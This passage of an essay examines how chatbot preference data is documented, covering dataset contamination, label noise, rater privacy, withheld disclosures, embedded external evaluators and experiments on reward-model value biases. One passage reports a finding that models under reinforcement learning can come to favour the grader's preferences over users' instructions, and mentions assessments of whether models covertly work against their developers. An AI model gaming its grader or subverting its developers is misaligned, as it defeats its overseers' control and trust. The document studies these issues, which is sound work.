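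### The overlap between Skywork's data and RewardBench

Skywork's case shows the value of publishing preference pairs as well as a description of them. The company trained its reward models on Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a selection of public preference data. Some of the training prompts turned out to overlap with prompts in RewardBench. A reward model that has already seen test questions can score well on them without judging new responses any better. Skywork removed about 5,000 pairs and released version 0.2, which *How Humans Help LLMs* describes as "a curated subset of publicly available preference data" with 77,000 samples.

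That description is accurate, but it would fit the earlier version equally well, so nobody could have discovered the overlap from it. People could find the overlap because they could compare the prompts with the test, and they could repeat the comparison after the correction. For a closed reward model, outsiders would have to take the developer's word that training and test data were separate. A paper that reports results for "the Skywork dataset" without giving the version number leaves readers unsure whether the overlap affected the results.

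A reward model can also score well on tests despite bad labels in its training data. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on four public datasets after reversing 30% of the labels. In 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and model, the reward model kept at least 90% of its best accuracy. Even the worst case, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's data, kept 79%.

A short calculation explains how this is possible. Suppose a share q of raters prefers A, and someone reverses a share p of the labels at random. The share of labels that favour A becomes

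q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p

If q is 90% and p is 30%, the result is 66%. This is still above 50%, so a reward model that learned it perfectly would choose A and count as correct. But the score gap falls from log(0.9/0.1), about 2.20, to log(0.66/0.34), about 0.66. During the chatbot's training, smaller gaps have the same effect as a larger penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the chatbot would learn the preference more weakly.

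Random labeling mistakes do less harm than consistent ones. If raters consistently chose the longer response even when it was worse, the reward model would learn to do the same, and it would still score well on test pairs from those raters. A dataset's creators can detect this only by checking a sample of labels against a separate standard, so the documentation should give the size of the sample, the standard and the number of labels that failed.

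## Why are so many fields left empty?

PRISM documented 1,500 raters on an academic budget, so frontier developers could presumably document theirs. Companies mostly blame competition. Critics and practitioners also cite reasons such as vendors, privacy, embarrassment and lack of time. Several of these may be true at once, but each explains only some of the twelve fields.

### Trade secrets

In Stanford CRFM's report on Anthropic, 11 of the first 18 entries contain the same explanation: the information is "proprietary", and Anthropic withholds it "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". This explanation appears for facts as different as the names of data vendors, the size of the training data and the mix of languages.

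Companies have a good reason to withhold the preference pairs themselves, because a competitor who obtained them could train on them without paying to collect them. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human judgement, Llama 2's 1.4 million pairs would have cost Meta at least $1.4 million. A summary of the raters has no such value, since knowing how many of them live in Nairobi, for example, wouldn't help a competitor build a better chatbot.

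Companies have more reason to withhold rater guidelines than they did in 2022, when a competitor who got hold of them still had to hire people to apply them. Now the competitor could paste them into an AI judge's prompt and produce labels for less than a cent each. But it could do the same with Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec, which are public, and the raters' instructions on political questions seem unlikely to be worth much more to it. A company could also publish those instructions and withhold others, such as those for judging code.

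IBM, the usual counterexample, shows that a company can sell a model without keeping its training data secret. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by members of the transparency index team, describes IBM as the only company that gave enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data. It was also the only one to let outside parties such as auditors see the data. But IBM acquired no new human data for Granite, so it had no rater guidelines to protect.

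IBM and the other two companies at the top of the index sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may well ask where a model's data came from before they sign a contract, but few ChatGPT users will. Wan and colleagues suggest that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to stand out.

Secrecy also explains the empty fields less well for open-weight developers. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have let competitors download their models and train on the outputs, yet Stanford HAI calls all three quite opaque. They may still want to keep secret how they train their next model.

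### What vendors know

Developers buy many judgements through contractors, who recruit and pay the raters, so a developer may not know how old its raters are or what they earn.

This could excuse gaps in the field on raters, but not an empty guidelines field, because the developer must have told the vendor what it wanted. When a vendor deals directly with the workers, Stanford CRFM asks the company to disclose only its own instructions to the vendor.

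Developers can also ask vendors for the missing facts. Anthropic's standard supplier agreement requires crowd-work vendors to meet minimum expectations on workers' wellbeing. A developer with such an agreement could also require vendors to report the number of raters, their countries and their pay. Vendors might resist, since disclosing pay rates would reveal their profit margins.

A company can earn the index's point for labour practices by admitting that it doesn't know what its raters earn, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all went without the point. This suggests that ignorance isn't the main obstacle, although companies that don't know may be too embarrassed to say so.

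Even a vendor's name can be sensitive. Wan and colleagues mention Meta's large deal for the labelling company Scale AI. Any other developer that then named Scale as a supplier would have revealed that it bought judgements from a company tied to a competitor.

### Forty raters and one recognisable person

Privacy is a serious objection when the pool of raters is small. Suppose a company has 40 raters (22 in Kenya, 10 in the United States, 5 in India and 3 in Brazil) and publishes a table that sorts them by country, five age bands, two genders and three levels of education. There are 4 × 5 × 2 × 3 = 120 possible combinations, so 40 people can fill at most a third of them, and many will be the only person in their row.

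One row might read "Brazil, woman, over 55, master's degree: 1". That annotator's colleagues will know who she is. If the table also gives religion, they will learn hers. If the company has released individual votes with the same profiles attached, they can look up how she judged every political prompt.

Coarser categories solve most of this. Under Stanford CRFM's 25% threshold for naming a country, which means ten people in a pool of 40, the company would name Kenya and the United States and group everyone else together. It could publish the other characteristics as separate lists:

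| Characteristic | Published groups |
|---|---|
| Country | Kenya 22, United States 10, elsewhere 8 |
| Age | Under 35: 26; 35 or over: 14 |
| Gender | Women 23, men 17 |
| Education | Degree 29, no degree 11 |

The smallest group now has eight people, and nobody can look up a combination of traits. But readers also can't tell whether the older raters were mostly American, so a difference between countries might be a difference between generations. The company could check that itself and publish the result: "US raters chose the even-handed answer less often than Kenyan raters, in both age groups."

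Updating a datasheet can also reveal personal information. If the first version lists 40 raters, nine of them Muslim, and the next lists 39, eight of them Muslim, anyone who knows who left learns that person's religion. Waiting to publish an update until several raters have changed would make this much harder.

None of this concerns the guidelines, the filters or the loss function, which a company can publish without describing a single rater.

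### Pay, lawsuits and bad publicity

Chalkidis offers a less flattering explanation, "labor obfuscation", meaning that companies obscure the human work on which their products depend. Since 2023, journalists have reported on data work that companies outsource, mostly to poorer countries, and Chalkidis found no acknowledgement of it in the developers' documents. The best-known report is Billy Perrigo's in *Time* in January 2023. It found that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour. (They were helping to build a detector for toxic text rather than comparing a chatbot's answers.)

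After a story like that, a communications department might well prefer to leave pay out. Companies that pay well have the most reason to publish what they pay, as Meta did for its Community Alignment project, so readers may reasonably suspect low pay when the field is blank. But a blank field is weak evidence, because a company that paid generously could have left it empty for any of the other reasons.

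Lawyers also have reason to be cautious, because a frank account of feedback data could help someone suing a company. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a dispute about books, for $1.5 billion. Feedback data could carry legal risk too. OpenAI disclosed in 2022 that it had told InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first when labeling training data. If a chatbot trained that way gave somebody dangerous advice today and they sued, they would probably cite that disclosure in the complaint.

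Withholding such documents protects a company only partly, since a court can order it to hand them over and employees can leak them. For example, reporters obtained xAI's onboarding documents for its tutors.

### Effort that nobody rewards

Documentation is also a chore. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) cites interviews with 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, which found that documentation was one of the biggest challenges in putting machine learning systems into production.

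Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) tested datasheets more directly by having 14 practitioners at one large technology company answer datasheet questions about data they worked with. The participants had documented their data mostly ad hoc, and they struggled to judge what a stranger to the data would need to know. They didn't connect the questions with the responsible use of AI, and they wanted to automate as many answers as possible, which Gebru and colleagues had hoped to prevent. These interviews predate ChatGPT and weren't about feedback data, where the intended reader is even less clear. A customer, an auditor and a rater would each want different information from an entry on filtering.

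Cost is a weak reason for a large developer to leave fields empty. Most of the twelve fields take about as long to complete for a million pairs as for twenty thousand. Suppose an employee spends a month on them, at a cost of $20,000. If each judgement costs a dollar, that adds about 1.4% to the cost of Llama 2's pairs, but more than 80% to the cost of the invented company's 20,000 pairs, which took 24,000 judgements. *ABOUT ML* (2019) warned that most corporate views on documentation came from large multinationals, and said that the process should also suit teams with fewer resources.

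Small teams generally leave fewer fields empty than large ones, which suggests that cost is not the main cause. Academic researchers can publish a well-documented dataset as a paper and collect citations, while a product team that does the same work mostly gives outsiders more to criticise.

Habit is a better-supported explanation. When the transparency index team began asking companies for reports in 2024, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, according to Wan and colleagues. They also set up internal procedures for answering. Much of that information can't have been closely guarded, and seems to have stayed private because nobody had asked for it in a standard form.

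### When there may be no raters

Some fields may be empty because developers now collect less human feedback. Chalkidis describes a growing reliance on model-generated data in place of large human collections. For Magistral, a reasoning model, Mistral limited reinforcement learning to problems with verifiable solutions. A developer that works this way can accurately write "does not apply" in the fields for raters and disagreement, and should do so rather than leave them blank.

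A general chatbot can't rely only on problems whose answers a program can check, because no program can check an answer about what the voting age should be. If an AI judge rates those answers instead of people, the excuses about vendors and privacy largely disappear, because a model has no privacy to protect and the developer needs the judge's prompt on file to run it. The remaining reasons for leaving fields empty are secrecy, cost and habit.

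The judge's criteria also deserve more attention. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions a finding from Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions or over what OpenAI's leadership says it wants. If so, the published Model Spec is a poor substitute for the instructions OpenAI gives its graders.

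### Could outsiders check the records in confidence?

A company that won't publish its records could still show them to outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". Anthropic therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their evidence and conclusions. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a similar but more restricted programme with four organisations.

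| Company | Assessor | Stated focus | Possible contact with feedback data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, a non-profit evaluator | Risk, including how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Employee-like access |
| Anthropic | Accenture, a consulting company | Attacks on models, alignment and safeguards | Access comparable to an employee's |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether training encouraged it | Relevant training data |
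| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' internal workings; monitoring of training | Not specified |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; monitoring | Samples of what the model did in training |
| OpenAI | Transluce, a non-profit laboratory | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Transcripts from training |

None of these assignments appears to be about feedback data, though some assessors could come across such data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that allow access to "training and evaluation data" where an assessment needs it. Apollo Research comes closest to studying feedback data, since it will presumably have to examine what OpenAI's graders rewarded. But it is looking for signs that training encouraged subversion, so it has no particular reason to ask who preferred response A in the voting-age case or who wrote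 the rule.

Companies could fairly easily add feedback data to what embedded evaluators review. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

Confidentiality can keep much of the most useful evidence out of a public report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. A similar table for feedback data would at least distinguish information that was withheld from information that was unknown.

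A committee of British MPs then asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. The risk of helping competitors is a reason not to publish information, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a committee that promises confidentiality.

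OpenAI's conditions could be a particular problem for a review of feedback data. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. InstructGPT's researchers once settled edge cases in a chat room. If staff told a reviewer how they settle edge cases today, the reviewer might have to leave that out, but could disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm it.

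Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) think the new programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged employee-level access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to what Altman pledged, and that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency".

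Confidential review would work best for facts. A reviewer could check the number of raters against payment records, recalculate how often they agreed and count the contested pairs that a filter removed, then publish only the totals. That would protect the raters and most of the trade secrets. It would help less with the guidelines, because a reviewer can confirm that raters received a rule favouring response A, but the chatbot's users have to read the rule to decide whether they accept it.

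## Would complete documentation show whose values were trained in?

Even if a developer published entries for all twelve fields, readers would learn whose values went into a chatbot only if they noticed the entries that mattered and the recorded choices affected how the chatbot behaves. Researchers have tested both conditions in experiments, although the experiments on readers used other material, such as photographs of faces and predictions of exam results.

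### What readers notice

Boyd's 2020 dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, contains the most direct test of datasheets. The experiment also appeared as an article in 2021. Boyd asked 23 machine learning engineers to plan a face recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to spot repeat thieves and suspicious behaviour. The engineers received 171 sample photographs, of which 71% showed men and 89% showed white people, and thought aloud for about 25 minutes as they worked. Eleven also received a datasheet, which included the facts that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white and that the people in them had not necessarily consented.

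Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem before anyone asked about one, compared with four of the 12 without a datasheet. One engineer joked about not caring while reading the sections on privacy, but said "Now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable" after reading that nobody had analysed the effect on the people photographed.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. If datasheets made no difference, randomly dividing the same 23 people would still give the datasheet group a lead at least this large about 15% of the time. In a short interview afterwards, which ended with a direct question about ethical or legal issues, the other eight engineers without a datasheet all named a problem too. Asking engineers directly about such issues may therefore achieve much of what a datasheet does.

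More documentation can also make readers less likely to notice problems. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) showed 83 people the output of a model that predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and everyone else would pass. One group saw each candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw all of this plus charts and profiles of similar candidates. The information was accurate, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

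People who saw everything agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the other two groups. In the group that saw the least, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either other group. The accuracy figure was especially misleading, because the model was right 93.7% of the time and one that passed every candidate would have been right 94.8% of the time.

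The two results are compatible, because Boyd's datasheet contained the facts that revealed the problem and Correll and colleagues deliberately left such facts out. The invented company could likewise truthfully report 20,000 pairs, sixty raters on two continents and a reward model with 71% accuracy, without mentioning that three staff wrote a rule against verdicts. Readers would probably find this report reassuring, but they need to know about the rule to understand the chatbot's answer on the voting age.

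Even complete documentation may not show a lay reader whose values were trained in. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (Chen, Jang and Sundar, 2025) reports three experiments with 769 people, who looked at photographs used to train a system that recognises emotions. In one version, all the happy faces were white and all the unhappy ones Black. According to Penn State's article on the research, *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most participants noticed no bias until the system started to make more mistakes on Black faces. Black participants were more likely to notice, mostly when the unhappy faces were Black. People at risk from a choice may be the quickest to recognise it, which is a reason not to leave the documentation to a company's own reviewers.

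Descriptions of raters are risky because they can increase trust without explaining anything. In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) tested the kind of disclosure that *CrowdWorkSheets* recommends on 430 people. Signs of careful labelling made the training data seem more credible, which raised trust in the system except when the system showed bias. In an experiment with 597 people, *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias* (2024) linked information about labellers' racial diversity to higher expectations of fairness and more trust. A company could gain much the same trust by writing "Our raters come from diverse backgrounds" without disclosing what it told those raters to prefer.

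### Which choices change the chatbot?

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, varied several of the choices that the twelve fields cover. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's responses to gender-related prompts. People who rated the same response gave different scores in about 85% of cases. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on different selections of these ratings.

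| What they changed | Reported difference in the trained models |
|---|---|
| Liberal raters instead of conservative ones | 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness |
| White raters instead of Black ones | 4.7 percentage points better on emotional awareness |
| Women instead of men | 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity |
| Five-point scale instead of a binary one | About 22% more reduction in toxicity |
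| Every rating kept instead of the majority's | About 53% more reduction in toxicity |

Ali and colleagues conclude that technical choices had stronger effects than the choice of raters. The table doesn't establish this, because the first three figures are differences in percentage points and the last two are relative changes. Keeping every rating also leaves about three times as many records as keeping one majority label per response, so the amount of data may explain part of the 53%. "Better" is debatable too, because the groups disagreed about which responses were emotionally aware. Still, the experiment supports asking for the raters' backgrounds, the rating scale and the rule for combining votes, since changing any of them changed the models.

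Filtering can matter just as much. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who contradicted themselves. One participant in PRISM scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. Response A in the voting-age example is a similar answer, so a rater who picks it today might pick B next week.

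Ghafouri and colleagues then analyzed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half, so removing inconsistent raters, which looks like quality control, also made the labels stricter.

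The abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but dropping one of two equal halves would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. In the appendix's simulations with five raters at a time, using only the more consistent half changed the majority label on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. It isn't clear how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

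Their measure of inconsistency is a value choice, or close to one. It compares the spread of a rater's scores within a theme with the spread in random sets of that rater's scores. A rater who thinks every prompt about weapons is equally dangerous will look consistent, while one who thinks a few are terrible and the rest harmless may look inconsistent, even if that rater would give the same scores again tomorrow. Removing the second rater would remove a moral distinction from the data, along with any noise.

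A form that contained only "We removed inconsistent raters" would hide all this. To show it, the company would have to define inconsistency and publish the average score before and after removing those raters. Comparing the raters' demographics before and after wouldn't help much, because age, income, politics and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues examined barely predicted who was inconsistent.

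The evidence on instructions is less direct. When Anthropic reworded its guidance on harmlessness, it also changed suppliers, so nobody can separate the two effects. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the pattern of answers. They also found a rater who gave one version of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a score of 100 and another version 0. If rewording a prompt can change a rating that much, rewording the guidelines probably matters too. But none of these experiments changed only the guidelines and then measured the finished chatbot.

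### Can outsiders find the values by looking?

When a developer releases its preference pairs, researchers can search them for values directly. In *Value Imprint*, Obi and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,501 preference records by the values they expressed, then trained a classifier to do the same for three whole datasets, including Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. Knowledge and information seeking were the most common values, while well-being, justice, and human and animal rights were among the least common.

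This helps find subjects that a dataset neglects, but it partly reflects what people ask chatbots about. It also wouldn't settle the voting-age case. Both responses give information about democracy, so they could get the same label even though a rater preferred one for a reason that matters politically.

Testing a reward model can reveal preferences that nobody would find in the preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) use a method from their 2025 work. They give a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have it score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as the answer. A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both with the same preference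 data.

To find out whether this was a fluke, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading open reward models with 54 versions of the question. They used words that experts had sorted into agency (individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships, such as "love" and "friends"). The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower, with a medium effect size.

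The same difference appeared in the probabilities that Llama and Gemma themselves assigned to these words, even in versions that had only been pretrained. Christian and colleagues then trained reward models built on both families, using the same data and settings for each. They repeated this with different sources and amounts of data and found the difference "surprisingly durable".

A likely reason is that the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the pairs in the dataset. When a question is unlike anything the raters compared, many scoring rules fit their choices equally well, and the starting model influences which one the reward model learns. A datasheet for the feedback data could therefore be complete and accurate and still not show this preference. The full set of twelve fields would at least include the starting model's name, so others would know to test it.

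These results come from one-word answers, and a higher score for "freedom" than for "love" may have little effect on a long reply about elections. Christian and colleagues infer from the highest-scoring words that the bias reaches finished chatbots, but measuring the chatbots' answers would give stronger evidence. Still, the results show that the values a reward model learns do not come only from its raters.

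The table compares what three kinds of record could show about why the invented company's chatbot gives both sides of the voting age debate and says nothing more.

| Question | Completed form | Published guidelines | Pairs with individual votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided that even-handed answers should win? | Yes | Only if they name their authors | No |
| What did raters have to look for? | Yes, if the guidelines are attached | Yes | Only by guessing from their choices |
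| Did raters follow the rule? | Only if the company checked a sample | No | Roughly, by counting how often they chose a verdict |
| How did the company count a 3–2 split? | Yes | Probably not | The split, but not what the company did with it |
| Which pairs did it discard? | Numbers and reasons | No | Only if the release includes them |
| Did Kenyan and US raters disagree? | If it gives results by country | No | Yes, if each vote has a country attached |
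| Did the starting model add its own preferences? | Only the starting model's name | No | No |

None of these records can answer the last question without tests of the reward model or the chatbot.

### Are people owed this account?

A company could accept all this evidence and still deny that it owes anyone the information. The argument that it does runs roughly as follows:

1. A widely used chatbot affects people who had no part in choosing its norms. Its answers on voting, for example, can affect people who never use it but live under the government that its users elect.
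2. Reasonable people disagree about many of these norms, so no expert can simply prove that response A should beat response B.
3. Those who exercise power over others on such a question owe them reasons that they can examine and dispute.
4. Where no answer is plainly correct, the reasons have to include how somebody chose it. People often accept a law they would have voted against because a fair process produced it.
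5. The company therefore owes people an account of who chose the norm, by what process and why.

The third step is a version of what political philosophers call public justification, which they usually apply to governments. Others have applied related ideas to AI. Ali and colleagues cite a 2020 paper in which Iason Gabriel argues that the central challenge is to find fair processes for deciding whose values count. Coyne draws on recent proposals that a model's outputs should be legitimate as well as correct.

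The third step is also the easiest to dispute, because newspapers influence voters too and nobody expects them to publish the minutes of their editorial meetings. Readers who dislike a paper's politics can buy another. The best reply is that anyone can work out a newspaper's political line because all its readers see the same pages, while a chatbot's is much harder to detect because each user sees only their own conversations. This makes the duty fairly strong for contested political and moral questions, especially for the largest developers, but much weaker for raters' formatting preferences, such as whether they like bullet points. The argument also supports publishing guidelines and decisions more clearly than publishing every label, since hardly anyone would need every label to dispute the rule.

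A company could satisfy this duty with vague answers that explain nothing, as Google more or less did with the phrase "human-preference data". The experiment by Correll and colleagues suggests that padding would make things worse. The best remedy is to ask for information that is hard to state vaguely, such as the full text of a rule, the date it took effect and the number of contested pairs that a filter removed. These entries should come before details that mostly impress. A company could still lie, but an employee, auditor or court can disprove a false number much more easily than a phrase like "diverse backgrounds".

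Labels can differ from the guidelines raters were given, so a reader who trusts the guidelines may be misled. Anthropic's raters, for example, rewarded broken links after its instructions had warned them about links. Unwritten rules make such mismatches more likely. According to Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021), who studied the documentation of image datasets, labelling companies generally use the categories their clients give them, and workers often trust their managers' judgement when in doubt.

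That is a good reason to publish guidelines with the result of a check on the labels. Without the guidelines, outsiders wouldn't know to look for a mismatch between the two. To measure how often raters contradict themselves, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing them some items twice, and calculate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Staff could also compare another sample of labels with the written guidelines.

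**Summaries can hide individual judgements.** Suppose 70% of the invented company's Nairobi raters prefer response A, but only 30% of its Ohio raters do. If all 60 raters judge the same number of contested pairs, A gets 58% of the votes and the best-fitting score gap is 0.32 in its favour. If the 18 Ohio raters judge two thirds of those pairs, A gets only 43% and the gap is 0.27 in B's favour. One chatbot would be trained to favour A and the other B, but the table of raters would be the same for both.

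Knowing a rater's group doesn't reveal much about that person's judgement either. Within each group that Ali and colleagues compared, raters' agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) tested how well a small model could imitate people's ratings of images. Giving the model their demographic groups improved the match only slightly and inconsistently, though a better model might have made more use of the information.

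A company can fix the first problem by publishing how the work on contested pairs was divided among raters. The second matters less than it seems to, because readers need descriptions of raters to check any claim that the raters represented the public, as well as to predict votes.

**Too few capable readers.** Most of the participants who looked at the happy and unhappy faces missed an obvious pattern, so chatbot users seem unlikely to study a loss function. Better design can help. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues asked 235 AI developers, compliance experts and members of the public to write an email for or against a proposed AI system. In all three groups, people who used a short card finished faster and wrote better emails than those who used a full report on the system's risks and benefits.

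Bogucka and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than a longer one, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short one. The lower trust may be appropriate if the longer card mainly added reassurance. A card for feedback data could state the rule on political questions, who wrote it and what role the raters played, with the full record below for specialists.

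Most people would probably never open the full record, but they could still benefit when others check it. Few people compared Skywork's training prompts with RewardBench, yet everyone who uses the corrected dataset benefits because they found the overlap. Journalists, researchers and campaign groups could check political guidelines in the same way, and a rule that favoured one party would probably become news even if only a few people read it.

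Disclosing a value does not justify it. Reporters have published some of what xAI told Grok's tutors about "woke ideology", but reading those instructions gives a person who thinks they are wrong no reason to change their mind. Similarly, if the invented company admitted that it chose even-handed answers because they attract fewer complaints, readers would know whose interests the rule served, and many might reject it.

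This objection is correct, and the best reply is to claim less for disclosure. A company can document how it chose a norm and still have chosen badly, but people need the documentation to say what was bad about the choice. The form therefore has to include the company's reasons, which Coyne finds are often partial or missing in technical reports. A critic can answer a reason such as "We favour answers without a verdict because we don't think a company should influence elections", for example by pointing out that presenting weak and strong arguments as equals can influence an election too. The critic would then need somebody at the company to reply, and perhaps to change the rule.
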